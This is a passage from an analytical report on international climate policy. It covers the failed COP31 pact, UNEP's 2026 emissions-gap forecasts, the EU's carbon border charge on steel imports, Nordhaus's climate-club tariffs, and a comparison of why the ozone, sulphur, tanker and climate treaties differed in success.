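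Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at the chimney, was not on the agenda when the meeting opened, but it entered a draft on 16 November. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers wanted it, while critics saw it as a reason to keep burning oil and gas. The last draft kept carbon capture and did not mention fossil fuels. The presidency seems to have expected the EU to give way, as it had at earlier summits, but Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, refused to endorse the draft. Britain, Norway, Panama and a group of the least developed countries joined him. Any one of the nearly 200 countries can block a decision, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*.

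Accounts of who was to blame differ. The EU's side counted about 130 countries behind its demand. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) wrote *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries. They report that blocs with more than 100 developing countries did not support the demand, and that many of these would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The two counts must overlap, because together they exceed the number of countries in the world. Some governments probably signed the EU's letter while their bloc's negotiators opposed it.

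Sources in the Turkish presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News a third version, in which Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The final draft referred indirectly to the 2023 agreement to move away from fossil fuels, which fits part of this account. But the EU itself said that an indirect reference was not enough, and it also objected to the emphasis on carbon capture.

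The failed pact would not have been binding, and most of these conferences have ended without such a declaration. Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items. They extended a programme on helping workers through the energy transition, set rules for a two-year programme of talks on climate finance, approved guidance for international carbon markets, and assigned UNEP to run a technology centre for developing countries. According to Libnanews' *COP31*, the finance decision sets a timetable but provides no new money.

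Some of the failed items matter more to how Paris works than the pact does. The parties could not agree on guidance for what national pledges should contain, which might have made them easier to compare. They also did not extend the work programme on cutting emissions or make progress on changing how the talks take decisions. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya resisted a timetable that would have delivered the next major UN science reports before the 2028 stocktake. Without comparable pledges and up-to-date science, it is harder to judge whether a country is doing enough, and the theory of publicity depends on such judgments.

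### Emissions now, and a gap that narrowed on paper

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, plus or minus 5.5 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a drop far too small to show that emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset the increase, partly because wildfires were smaller.

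UNEP also forecasts how warm the world will be by 2100 if governments carry on as they are, if they keep their pledges, and if they also reach "net zero", the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The figures are levels that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below:

| | October 2026 forecast | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
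| All pledges met | 2.6°C | 2.5°C |
| Pledges and net-zero promises met | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The outlook under pledges got worse because the United States left and because UNEP revised its figures for past emissions upwards. Yet the gap between pledges and policies, which is supposed to show how far governments are from doing what they promised, became smaller. This happened because the American pledge no longer counts, so UNEP uses the emissions expected from American policies in both totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that current policies will bring American emissions to 6 billion tonnes in 2035 against a pledge of 3 billion, and emissions in the rest of the world to 50 billion against a pledge of 46 billion. The gap is 3 billion tonnes for the United States plus 4 billion for everyone else, or 7 billion in total. When the United States leaves, the gap falls to 4 billion, although no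 country has cut its emissions. UNEP finds that, apart from this change, there has been little progress in bringing policies into line with pledges.

Another of UNEP's gaps shrank for a similar reason. Until 2025, UNEP compared pledges with a path that kept warming close to 1.5°C and assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. Measured against that path, emissions in 2035 would be 25 billion tonnes too high even if countries met all their pledges, including the conditional ones. UNEP now considers that path impossible. On its new path, which starts in 2025, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100 through the removal of about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The gap is 16 billion tonnes against this easier path.

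### What brought the forecasts down

Before the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to PBS's *Climate fighting efforts have barely moved the needle, UN report finds*. It is now heading for 2.8°C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in the lower projection.

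Some of the fall in projected warming comes from changes in forecasting. UNEP's projection under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, and new methods accounted for about a third of the year's overall improvement. Forecasters in 2015 also expected faster growth in coal and oil than occurred, and they would have discovered that error with or without a treaty.

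Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Had the earlier rate continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 63 billion tonnes, 5 billion more than they were. That difference is a generous upper limit on what the Paris Agreement had achieved by then, because it includes the whole slowdown since the agreement, including the effects of the pandemic and a slower Chinese economy. China's coal boom had ended by 2014, and world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were already nearly flat in 2015, before any country had a Paris pledge to carry out.

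#### Solar power and batteries

Solar power has been the largest surprise since 2015. It has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios that year assumed, and renewable electricity as a whole has grown three times faster. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time cumulative production has doubled, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. Prices were already falling well before Paris. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, Chinese manufacturers built factories to meet the demand, and by 2015 panels cost less than a quarter of what they had in 2008. Lithium-ion battery packs similarly fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $115 in 2024, as makers of phones, laptops and then electric cars bought more and more of them.

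These price falls eased the free-rider problem by making it cheaper to cut emissions, even for countries that had promised nothing. A country that subsidised solar panels in 2005 helped pay for a benefit that everyone later shared, which the ten-country model predicts it would not do. Germany and China had other reasons to spend the money, including energy security, jobs and exports. Paris may have sped up the price falls by persuading investors that demand would last, but it did not start them.

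#### National policy

UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. Policies for the electricity sector reduced emissions by 9 per cent on average compared with what would have happened without them. Carbon taxes and emissions trading cut emissions by 5 to 13 per cent, with wide variation. But many of the policies did not result from the Paris Agreement. The EU's carbon market, for example, opened in 2005 under the Kyoto Protocol.

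The United States has left Paris twice, which allows a rough test of whether membership affects emissions. Its emissions fell between 2017 and 2020, while Trump was first withdrawing, mainly because cheap gas was replacing coal and then because of the pandemic. The forecast for its 2030 emissions has since risen by 0.9 billion tonnes because Congress and the administration changed domestic law. Neither episode suggests that membership itself has an effect, but this evidence is limited because American presidents who dislike Paris tend to dislike climate policy as well.

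The Paris Agreement has had an influence through the law in some countries. In March 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government's climate act left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later generations. The act had taken its temperature limit from the agreement, and the judges held the government to it. Within months Germany moved its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. Few governments had a net-zero target in 2015, and most large economies have adopted one since, helped by the agreement's goal of balancing emissions and removals later this century. These promises account for the difference between 2.6°C and 2.1°C in UNEP's forecasts. They are also the least certain part of the forecasts, because most of the target dates fall decades after the governments that set them will have left office.

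Cheaper technology therefore probably explains most of the real improvement since 2015, and national subsidies explain much of the fall in its cost. Paris's direct effect on emissions is too small to detect with available methods. Its indirect effect, through courts, investors and the habit of submitting a plan, could reduce warming by some tenths of a degree if governments keep their later promises, and by almost nothing if they do not.

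India shows how much the price of cleaner energy matters. In 2015 it announced plans to double its coal production, and Barrett complained that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". He thought other countries should have offered to pay the extra cost of a cleaner source and had a penalty ready in case India refused, but they did neither. That extra cost has since shrunk, and solar power is now cheaper than coal for some uses. Preliminary figures in Daily Sabah show India's emissions falling in 2025, although UNEP still expects them to rise over the rest of the decade.

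## Border carbon charges and climate clubs

After India announced its coal plans in 2015, Barrett wanted other countries to have a penalty ready. Trade restrictions were the obvious choice, since the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members had cost its members little. In January 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon dioxide emitted in making certain goods. This is the largest attempt so far to use trade for climate policy, but the EU designed it to stop leakage. A measure that could make other countries join a treaty would have to be much harsher.

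### Stopping leakage or forcing countries to join

Barrett describes how a government with a carbon price can stop production from moving abroad by charging importers the same price for every tonne emitted in making their goods and refunding the price to its own exporters. Domestic and foreign producers then face equal carbon costs in both markets. However, a country with no carbon price still benefits from other countries' cuts, so free-riding continues.

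To end free-riding, a penalty must make staying out cost more than joining. A charge on the carbon in traded goods is usually too small, because most emissions come from power stations, vehicles and buildings whose output is not exported. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. In an invented example, a country emits 1,000 million tonnes a year, including 20 million from making goods for the treaty's members. A border charge of $50 a tonne would cost it at most $1 billion. If it joined and adopted the same carbon price at home, it would cut 300 million tonnes at an average cost of $25 a tonne, or $7.5 billion in total, so it stays out. A 5 per cent tariff on all $400 billion of its exports to members would come to $20 billion. Even if the members' own consumers paid half of that, the country would lose $10 billion, more than the cost of joining.

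A border charge also has to be accurate, which is difficult because identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending on where their factories get electricity. A penalty can be "blunt by design", in Barrett's words, and ideally members would never have to impose it. But he doubted that such penalties would work for carbon. More severe punishments are usually less credible. They may also lack legitimacy, because nobody has an agreed right to decide how much each country should cut, and a country punished for rejecting a treaty it considers unfair may retaliate. The penalty would also have to apply to members that break their promises, or countries could avoid it by joining and doing nothing.

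### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested whether tariffs on non-members could hold a climate agreement together. Members of his hypothetical club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or a carbon market. They also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon it took to make them. Nordhaus ignored the carbon in each product because all of a non-member's emissions harm others, including those from goods it never exports.

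Nordhaus's model uses 2011 data and divides the world into 15 regions, each either a single country, such as China, or a group of smaller ones. A region outside the club sets a carbon price that reflects only the damage it suffers. For a country with a tenth of the world's output, that is about a tenth of the price that would be best for the world. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. For each combination, he searched for a club membership that no group of regions would gain by changing, which is a stricter test than checking whether any single region would gain by leaving or joining.

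He illustrates the effect with the United States, assuming a carbon price of $25 a ton and a club that already includes the other rich countries. The figures are net gains in billions of dollars a year:

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

In Nordhaus's model, the United States does better as a free-rider if the club sets no tariff on outsiders. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining brings it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling to it. Members therefore want to punish outsiders, unlike the members of the ten-country treaty. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders never retaliate, and retaliation could wipe out these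 gains.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the club always fell apart. With tariffs, the outcome depended on the carbon price:

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all regions join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at tariffs of 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | All join at tariffs of 2–3% |
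| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

The American example helps explain why the $100 club fails. In the model, doubling the carbon price doubles the cut in emissions and quadruples its cost. Joining costs the United States a net $8.2 billion at $25, so it would cost about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100. The 4 per cent tariff is worth $52 billion to the United States at every carbon price, which is more than the cost of joining at $50 but far less than the cost at $100. Each region that stays out also shrinks the market in which outsiders face the tariff, so the others have less reason to join. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target.

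This is a serious limit, because holding warming to 1.5°C requires cuts closer to those in the bottom row of the table than the top. The EU's carbon price was about €82 in autumn 2026, which is already between $50 and $100 in 2011 dollars. Cheaper clean technology would help, because it lowers the cost of joining at any carbon price.

Countries whose economies depend on coal and heavy industry would be the hardest to bring in. South Africa joined in 45 per cent of the combinations that included a tariff, India in 53 per cent, China in 63 per cent and the EU in 83 per cent. Countries would also disagree about the carbon price. If each ton did $25 of damage worldwide, China would prefer a price of $14 and the EU $38. Nordhaus acknowledged that international trade law would have to change to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. He presented the club as an extended example, not a treaty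 proposal, and warned of the danger to the trading system.

### How the EU charges for carbon at the border

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Companies in the EU that make these goods must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Governments have given them many of the allowances free to keep them from moving abroad. The EU is phasing in the border charge to replace the free allowances, which it plans to end by 2034. That date may slip, because several member states want a delay and, according to Argus Media's *EU ETS review 2026* (2026), the latest review of the carbon market focused on relief for industry. The EU does not refund exporters' carbon costs, so its companies remain at a disadvantage in markets abroad.

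Importers must buy certificates at the EU's carbon price, which was €82.32 a tonne for goods imported in the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). Those who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt because a small proportion of importers accounts for the vast majority of the emissions (Council of the EU, 2025). Importers have owed the charge since January 2026 but cannot buy certificates until 1 February 2027, according to Silva's *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026). So nobody had paid by December 2026, and the first certificates are due by 30 September 2027.

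The charge on a tonne of steel depends heavily on whether the mill supplies verified emissions data. If an Indian mill supplies none for its hot-rolled steel, the importer must use the EU's default value for India. GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?* gives this as 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 4.71 with the 10 per cent mark-up for 2026. The importer then subtracts an amount to match the free allowances EU steelmakers receive, which was 1.53 tonnes in the draft rules described in EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM benchmarks show high costs on defaults*. The remaining 3.18 tonnes cost about €262 at €82.32 a tonne. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* reports a sale of such steel to an Italian buyer for about €430 a tonne, so the charge would add more than half to the price.

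The charge is much lower on steel from a mill that proves lower emissions. Assous, Barré and Oscari (2026), in *The EU CBAM's real impact on India*, a study from the think tank Sandbag, put India's average at 2.13 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of crude steel. With the same deduction, a buyer of steel from a mill at that level would pay about €50 a tonne, rising to €175 once the free allowances and the matching deduction have gone. According to Riddell and Bonnet (2026), in *Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, the mark-up on default values rises to 30 per cent in 2028, which gives mills a growing reason to measure their emissions.

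Because the charge applies mostly to raw materials, a foreign manufacturer can avoid it by turning steel into a simple product before shipping it. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. This would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. The deal also lets the EU temporarily suspend the charge for some goods if it causes severe harm or if prices keep rising. The parliament had opposed that clause, according to EFE's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026).

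### Have other countries priced carbon in response?

Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home, so a government that introduces a carbon price keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt from the charge because they share the EU's carbon market or have linked theirs to it. Britain agreed in 2025 to work towards a link.

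Several other exporters have also moved toward carbon pricing. Turkey, which Assous and colleagues expect to face the largest bill, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market. China extended its own market that year from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. India is setting one up, and in October 2026 its officials were still discussing with the EU how the border charge would account for it, according to ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026). The charge probably hastened some of these decisions, but it is hard to say by how much, since China had planned to include heavy industry years before the EU adopted the charge. Fastmarkets' *Margins on the line* (2025) found that more than half of the EU's steel and aluminium imports still came from countries without carbon pricing.

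The EU's border charge gives most governments only a weak reason to price carbon across a whole industry. India produced 165 million tonnes of steel in 2025 and sold about 3.4 million to the EU, according to Mint's *India-EU FTA* (2026). A carbon price on all Indian steel would apply to 48 tonnes for every tonne sent to Europe. Exporters can deduct from the charge only the carbon price they have paid, so a carbon market that gives companies free allowances does little to reduce it. The EU did not publish draft rules on these deductions until May 2026.

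Indian companies can respond more cheaply by sending their lower-emission steel to Europe. This "resource shuffling" lowers the charge without lowering emissions. *Steelmakers rework production, strengthen compliance as CBAM kicks in* (Kumar, 2026) cites an executive at a large steelmaker who said the company sends steel from electric furnaces, which melt scrap, to Europe and sells its blast-furnace steel elsewhere. Assous and colleagues estimate that India's exporters would owe €762 million in 2034 if every shipment had the country's average emissions, but €407 million if they sent steel from suitable existing plants, which would need no new investment. Higher steel prices in Europe would reduce their net cost to €79 million. The EU already stops a factory with several production lines from reporting only its cleanest one, and the December deal gives officials more powers against shuffling.

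Trade figures cannot yet show the charge's effect. EU imports of one common type of Indian steel coil rose from 90,000 tonnes in the first seven months of 2025 to 517,000 in the same months of 2026. SMM's *CBAM Costs and Emissions Data Reshape European Procurement of Indian Steel* attributes the timing of these shipments to import quotas, and the low 2025 figure partly to an anti-dumping investigation. However, a small steelmaker in Gujarat said in Down To Earth's *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that some customers who used to buy one or two containers had disappeared.

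### Objections and concessions

India, China, Brazil and South Africa have criticised the charge at the World Trade Organization, and Russia opened a formal dispute there in May 2025. India mainly argues that the charge passes part of the cost of Europe's climate policy to poorer countries, even though the UN climate treaties say rich countries should do more.

WTO rules require members to treat imports from all other members alike, and no worse than similar domestic goods. Environmental measures can qualify for an exception, but not if they discriminate arbitrarily. The EU defends its border charge by arguing that its own producers pay the same carbon price. Its case is weaker where EU producers still receive free allowances, which importers must rely on a deduction to offset, and where default emissions values differ by country. In December 2025, traders calculated from draft values that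 the charge on a tonne of hot-rolled steel would be just over €80 from Turkey or Vietnam but more than €500 from Indonesia, according to SteelOrbis' *Stable EU HRC prices contrast with weak trading and CBAM-driven anxiety* (2025).

The United States obtained a concession through trade talks instead. In August 2025 the EU promised it "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge, citing American concerns about small and medium-sized businesses. Two months earlier, the EU's ambassador in Delhi had said the charge was not a trade matter and had no place in trade talks with India. After the EU's promise to the United States, India asked for equal treatment. Its January 2026 trade agreement with the EU entitles it to any concession that the EU gives another country, according to The Indian Express' *India-EU deal* (2026). An Indian official said India could impose equivalent costs on the EU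 if the charge hurt Indian interests. India got no exemption, but the EU promised €500 million to help it cut emissions.

### Would a harsher penalty be credible?

The EU has so far kept its charge, and has provisionally agreed to extend it, despite objections from most of its large trading partners. This is some evidence against Barrett's worry about credibility, but only for measures against leakage. European steelmakers want the charge because it protects them from cheaper imports, just as makers of CFC substitutes wanted the ozone treaty's trade ban. A tariff on all goods from countries with weak climate policies would have fewer such supporters and many more opponents, including European companies that buy from those countries or sell to them.

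The EU's August 2025 agreement with the United States suggests that it would not impose a climate club tariff on the Americans. In that agreement it promised flexibility on its carbon charge and accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports without retaliating. That tariff is higher than any Nordhaus modelled, so a government can impose a blunt tariff without facing retaliation. But the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, and a climate club without it would have to threaten the country best able to retaliate.

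Border carbon charges are also hard to apply because making almost any product emits carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban covered goods that contained CFCs, not goods merely made with them. Nearly all the carbon dioxide that border charges target comes from making goods, so inspectors cannot find it in the goods. The EU therefore has to rely on verifiers in foreign factories, and even after the planned extension its charge will cover only a limited set of metal products and basic materials.

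Barrett's alternative was a separate treaty for each industry that competes internationally, starting with aluminium, where 12 countries accounted for 82 per cent of production and smelters used only two technologies. Every country would meet the same standard, poorer ones would receive money to do so, and members would restrict trade with outsiders. He thought these restrictions would be credible because they would reduce leakage and members would not want outsiders to have an unfair trade advantage, and legitimate because of the payments to poorer countries. The EU's charge covers several of the industries he had in mind and has the support of producers, but the EU set the rules alone and keeps the revenue. Its €500 million for India is less than the €762 million that could be charged on Indian exports in 2034 alone if exporters changed nothing.

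## Why some agreements worked and others did not

Barrett's proposed aluminium treaty would have copied the features he credits for the ozone treaty's success, including payments to poorer countries and trade restrictions on countries that did not join. Other researchers credit different causes, such as American self-interest, the influence of scientists or DuPont's profits. The table compares six cases on the features these explanations rely on.

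| | CFCs | HFCs | Sulphur in Europe | Oil from tankers | Kyoto and Paris | Ship emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading polluter gains by acting alone | Yes | Partly, by selling substitutes | Partly, as some sulphur falls at home | No | No, on 1990s estimates | No |
| Cost of substitutes | Low | Low | Moderate, then low with gas | Moderate | High, now falling | High |
| Number of producers | Few firms | Few firms | Dozens of power stations per country | Few shipyards, many owners | Nearly every business and household | Over 30,000 ships |
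| Trade lever | Ban on trade with outsiders | Same ban from 2033 | None | Ports can detain ships | None | Ports could detain ships |
| Payments to poorer countries | Yes | Yes | None | None | Project credits, promised finance | Planned |
| Ease of measurement | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy for equipment, hard for discharges | Easy for fuel, hard for forests and farms | Easy for fuel use, hard for fuel's origin |
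| Strength of losing industry | Weak | Weak | Strong at first in Britain | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Result so far | Almost complete phase-out | Early cuts, most still to come | Large cuts, treaty's share disputed | Over 90% of ships equipped | Little measurable effect | Not adopted |

CFCs had every advantage in the table and carbon dioxide had almost none, so comparing Montreal with Kyoto, as many writers do, cannot show which advantage mattered. The other cases are more useful. Sulphur emissions fell without trade pressure or payments, tanker owners installed equipment they did not want, and the plan for ship emissions stalled even though ports could have enforced it.

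### National self-interest

Sunstein concludes from the ozone and climate cases that a country will favour an agreement if it would gain by cutting pollution alone and gain much more if others joined in. It will probably refuse if it would lose whether it cut pollution alone or with others. He allows for exceptions, since well-organised companies may talk a government out of a good agreement and voters may demand a bad one.

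This explanation assumes that national costs and benefits determine governments' positions, and that the largest polluters' positions determine whether a treaty works. The history of ozone and climate supports the first assumption. The United States pushed for strong controls on CFCs while European governments held back, and on climate they swapped roles, so neither side's position came from a fixed attitude to treaties. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates help to explain the swap. They expected 2.5°C of warming to cost western Europe 2.83 per cent of its income, compared with 0.45 per cent for the United States and 0.22 per cent for China. The two largest emitters therefore had little to lose, while African countries would lose 3.91 per cent but emitted so little that cutting their own emissions would hardly have helped them.

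Self-interest also explains why Norway campaigned for sulphur controls while Britain resisted them. It explains less about tanker rules, since most shipping states expected to lose from a requirement for segregated ballast tanks but accepted it because the United States threatened something worse.

California is the hardest case for Sunstein's account. In 2006 the state passed a law to cut its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, about 25 per cent below the forecast. By itself the law would have no noticeable effect on the climate, and Californians would pay for it. Sunstein replies that the state was gambling that others would follow and that new technology would lower the cost. If this did not happen, it could relax the law. He also attributes the law partly to the state's electoral politics.

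That is a plausible account of California, but allowing such exceptions makes the theory hard to refute. Whenever a government acts against its country's interest, somebody can say that voters or companies made it do so. The theory is better at predicting which governments will lead and which will resist than how far the others will follow.

### Shared expert understanding

Governments need experts to tell them where their interests lie, and the political scientist Peter Haas argues that these experts can change the outcome. He calls them an epistemic community, a network whose members agree on the science and share values and policy goals. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) describes how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write policy. He concludes that this network influenced the timing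 and strictness of the controls. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator on ozone, also told the Senate that scientists had played a critical role.

This can explain a treaty only if experts broadly agree and have access to governments, and governments are unsure enough to be persuaded. The sulphur talks fit well. EMEP's table showed each government where its pollution fell, and Britain's electricity board changed its position after joint research with Norway and Sweden. Ozone fits too, although delegates in Montreal signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole. The tanker rules fit less well, because governments adopted them while scientists still disagreed about whether the oil did lasting harm.

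Climate change is the biggest difficulty for Haas because world emissions have grown even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has reported broad scientific agreement for decades. Haas responds in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that works on science and diplomacy. He says some Americans felt that the ozone treaty had moved too fast, so governments made the IPCC slow and cumbersome and let diplomats write its summaries for policymakers. He thinks government-appointed experts tend to give the advice governments want.

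A faster panel might have helped, but it would not have removed the Senate's objections to Kyoto, which concerned cost and the exemption for developing countries, not whether the planet was warming. Expert agreement probably matters most when a government can afford the remedy but doesn't know how much the pollution is harming it.

### Substitutes and profit

DuPont's change of position suggests that a treaty succeeds when the companies that make a pollutant can profit from replacing it. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, treats companies' control of technology as central to the history of ozone protection. He accepts that regulation encouraged innovation, but disputes the usual view that governments set standards and companies merely adapt. Adil Najam of Boston University told GESDA that the leading Western producers were facing new competitors in Mexico, India,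 China and South Africa. A ban on CFCs would hurt those competitors more, because the Western firms already knew how to make substitutes.

Jehn explains the resistance to climate treaties the same way. The companies that made CFCs had many other products, whereas a fossil fuel company has little else to sell. The delay over methyl bromide also fits this explanation, since its users had no substitute to sell.

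However, cheap substitutes were partly a result of the ozone treaty, because DuPont needed a law to create buyers for them. Benedick recalled that the talks seemed unlikely to succeed when they began, and Barrett thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

Segregated ballast tanks fit the profit explanation worst, because owners installed them even though they cost money and earned nothing. The best reply is that owners could afford the tanks because their competitors had to pay for them too and the oil trade carried on. Ship emissions pose the opposite problem. Container lines had already spent heavily on ships for green fuels, and the industry's main association supported the plan to cut emissions, but oil exporters and the United States opposed it and had more influence. An explanation based on profit therefore has to account for how much influence the winners and losers each have.

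PFAS, a group of thousands of long-lasting fluorine compounds, may provide a further test of whether profit explains the Montreal Protocol's success. If it does, a treaty on PFAS should be much harder to reach. Ans Kolk, who studies business at the University of Amsterdam, told GESDA that she had hoped the largest producers would look harder for substitutes, as the CFC makers did. The producers have had too little incentive to do so, and PFAS have many more uses than CFCs, from cookware and textiles to oil and aviation.

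### Enforcement

Barrett agrees that ozone loss was an unusually favourable problem, partly because it harmed every country, but he thinks the treaty's design still made a huge difference. Its limits apply to consumption as well as production, so a country cannot comply by moving a factory abroad and importing its output. Its cuts are also permanent. Barrett considers the threat of lost trade for non-members the most important feature, and says it worked without members ever having to carry it out.

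The threat of trade restrictions can explain the result only if some countries joined because of it. Taiwan's behaviour supports this, since it followed the treaty's timetable even though it could not join or receive money. The evidence is less clear for countries that could draw on the Fund. Frank Biermann, who studies global environmental governance at Utrecht University, says researchers still don't know whether the money or the trade restrictions mattered more.

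*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* estimates that the Kigali Amendment lowered members' yearly HFC emissions by about 12 per cent of their 1990 level. The paper attributes the contrast with Kyoto and Paris to Kigali's trade penalties and funding, but the result does not show that either caused the cuts. The ban on trade in HFCs does not begin until 2033, although companies may have acted early because they expected it. The countries that the study counts as having made the cuts were industrial ones, which receive none of that funding.

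The sulphur protocols are a difficult case for Barrett's theory because they had no trade penalty, yet members cut their emissions far more than the first protocol required. His theory can explain this if the protocols required little beyond what governments already wanted to do, since such a treaty needs no enforcement. The evidence on the flat 30 per cent target supports that explanation. But if Isaksen is right that the wider process made a large difference, something other than punishment changed what governments did.

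The Net-Zero Framework for ship emissions had stronger enforcement than Kyoto or Paris, and its opponents fought to stop it before it could bind them. Barrett had warned that penalties lead governments to ask for weaker limits. Enforcement can hold a treaty together once countries have accepted it, but it also gives reluctant countries more reason to block it.

### What states would have done anyway

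Sceptics of all these explanations argue that most treaties achieve little, because states sign the ones that match their existing plans. If so, the countries that accept limits should be those already most inclined to cut emissions.

The same paper tested this on about 165 countries. Richer and more democratic countries were much more likely to accept Kyoto limits, and also more likely to make firm pledges under Paris. Countries more exposed to heat, flooding and rising seas were less likely to accept limits, probably because many of them are poor. The choice of comparison then changed the estimated effect of Kyoto completely:

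| | Members' emissions compared with the synthetic control, as a share of 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| Without adjusting for income and democracy | 25% lower |
| After adjusting for income and democracy | 1% higher, not statistically significant |

The sceptical view also fits the flat sulphur target, the US–Canada agreement and the early American cuts in CFCs. It fits the phase-out of CFCs in developing countries much less well. Some Chinese factories later went back to making CFC-11 illegally, which suggests that CFCs would have kept selling without a ban. This weakens the sceptical argument that developing countries would have switched anyway once Western companies had made substitutes cheaper.

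Segregated tanks are also hard for sceptics to explain, since no owner had a reason to buy them. The sceptics' best answer is that the United States planned to require the tanks on large new tankers using its ports, so many owners would have had to install them anyway. American power would then explain the tanks better than the treaty does. But the American rule would not have covered tankers that never called at American ports.

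Some defenders of Kyoto think sceptics overlook its influence on later policy. The political scientist Alexander Thompson, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Twelve Years Ago, the Kyoto Protocol Set the Stage*, called the protocol an important first step towards an international plan. The EU's carbon market, which opened under Kyoto and continued after its emissions limits ended, is some evidence for this. Such effects are real, but they are so spread out that almost any later policy could count as one.

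### What a handful of cases can prove

The six cases in the table are enough to disprove a simple rule. If the sulphur talks achieved anything, a trade lever is not essential, and the stalled shipping plan shows that port enforcement is not enough. But six cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, since seven features that are either present or absent can combine in 128 ways. The cases are also not independent. Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol, Paris followed from Kyoto's failings, and the United States had a large influence on nearly every outcome. Researchers also tend to study treaties that succeeded or failed conspicuously.

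In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm; for example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour.

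*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the study for policymakers, reports that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they included enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Barrett's emphasis on enforcement and counts against the Paris Agreement, which relies mainly on transparency.

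However, the finding on enforcement rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the study covered five environmental treaties, two of which had enforcement clauses, and 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, none of which did. Outside trade, the study therefore compares two environmental treaties that had enforcement clauses with 31 treaties that had none, and anything else unusual about those two could have produced the result.

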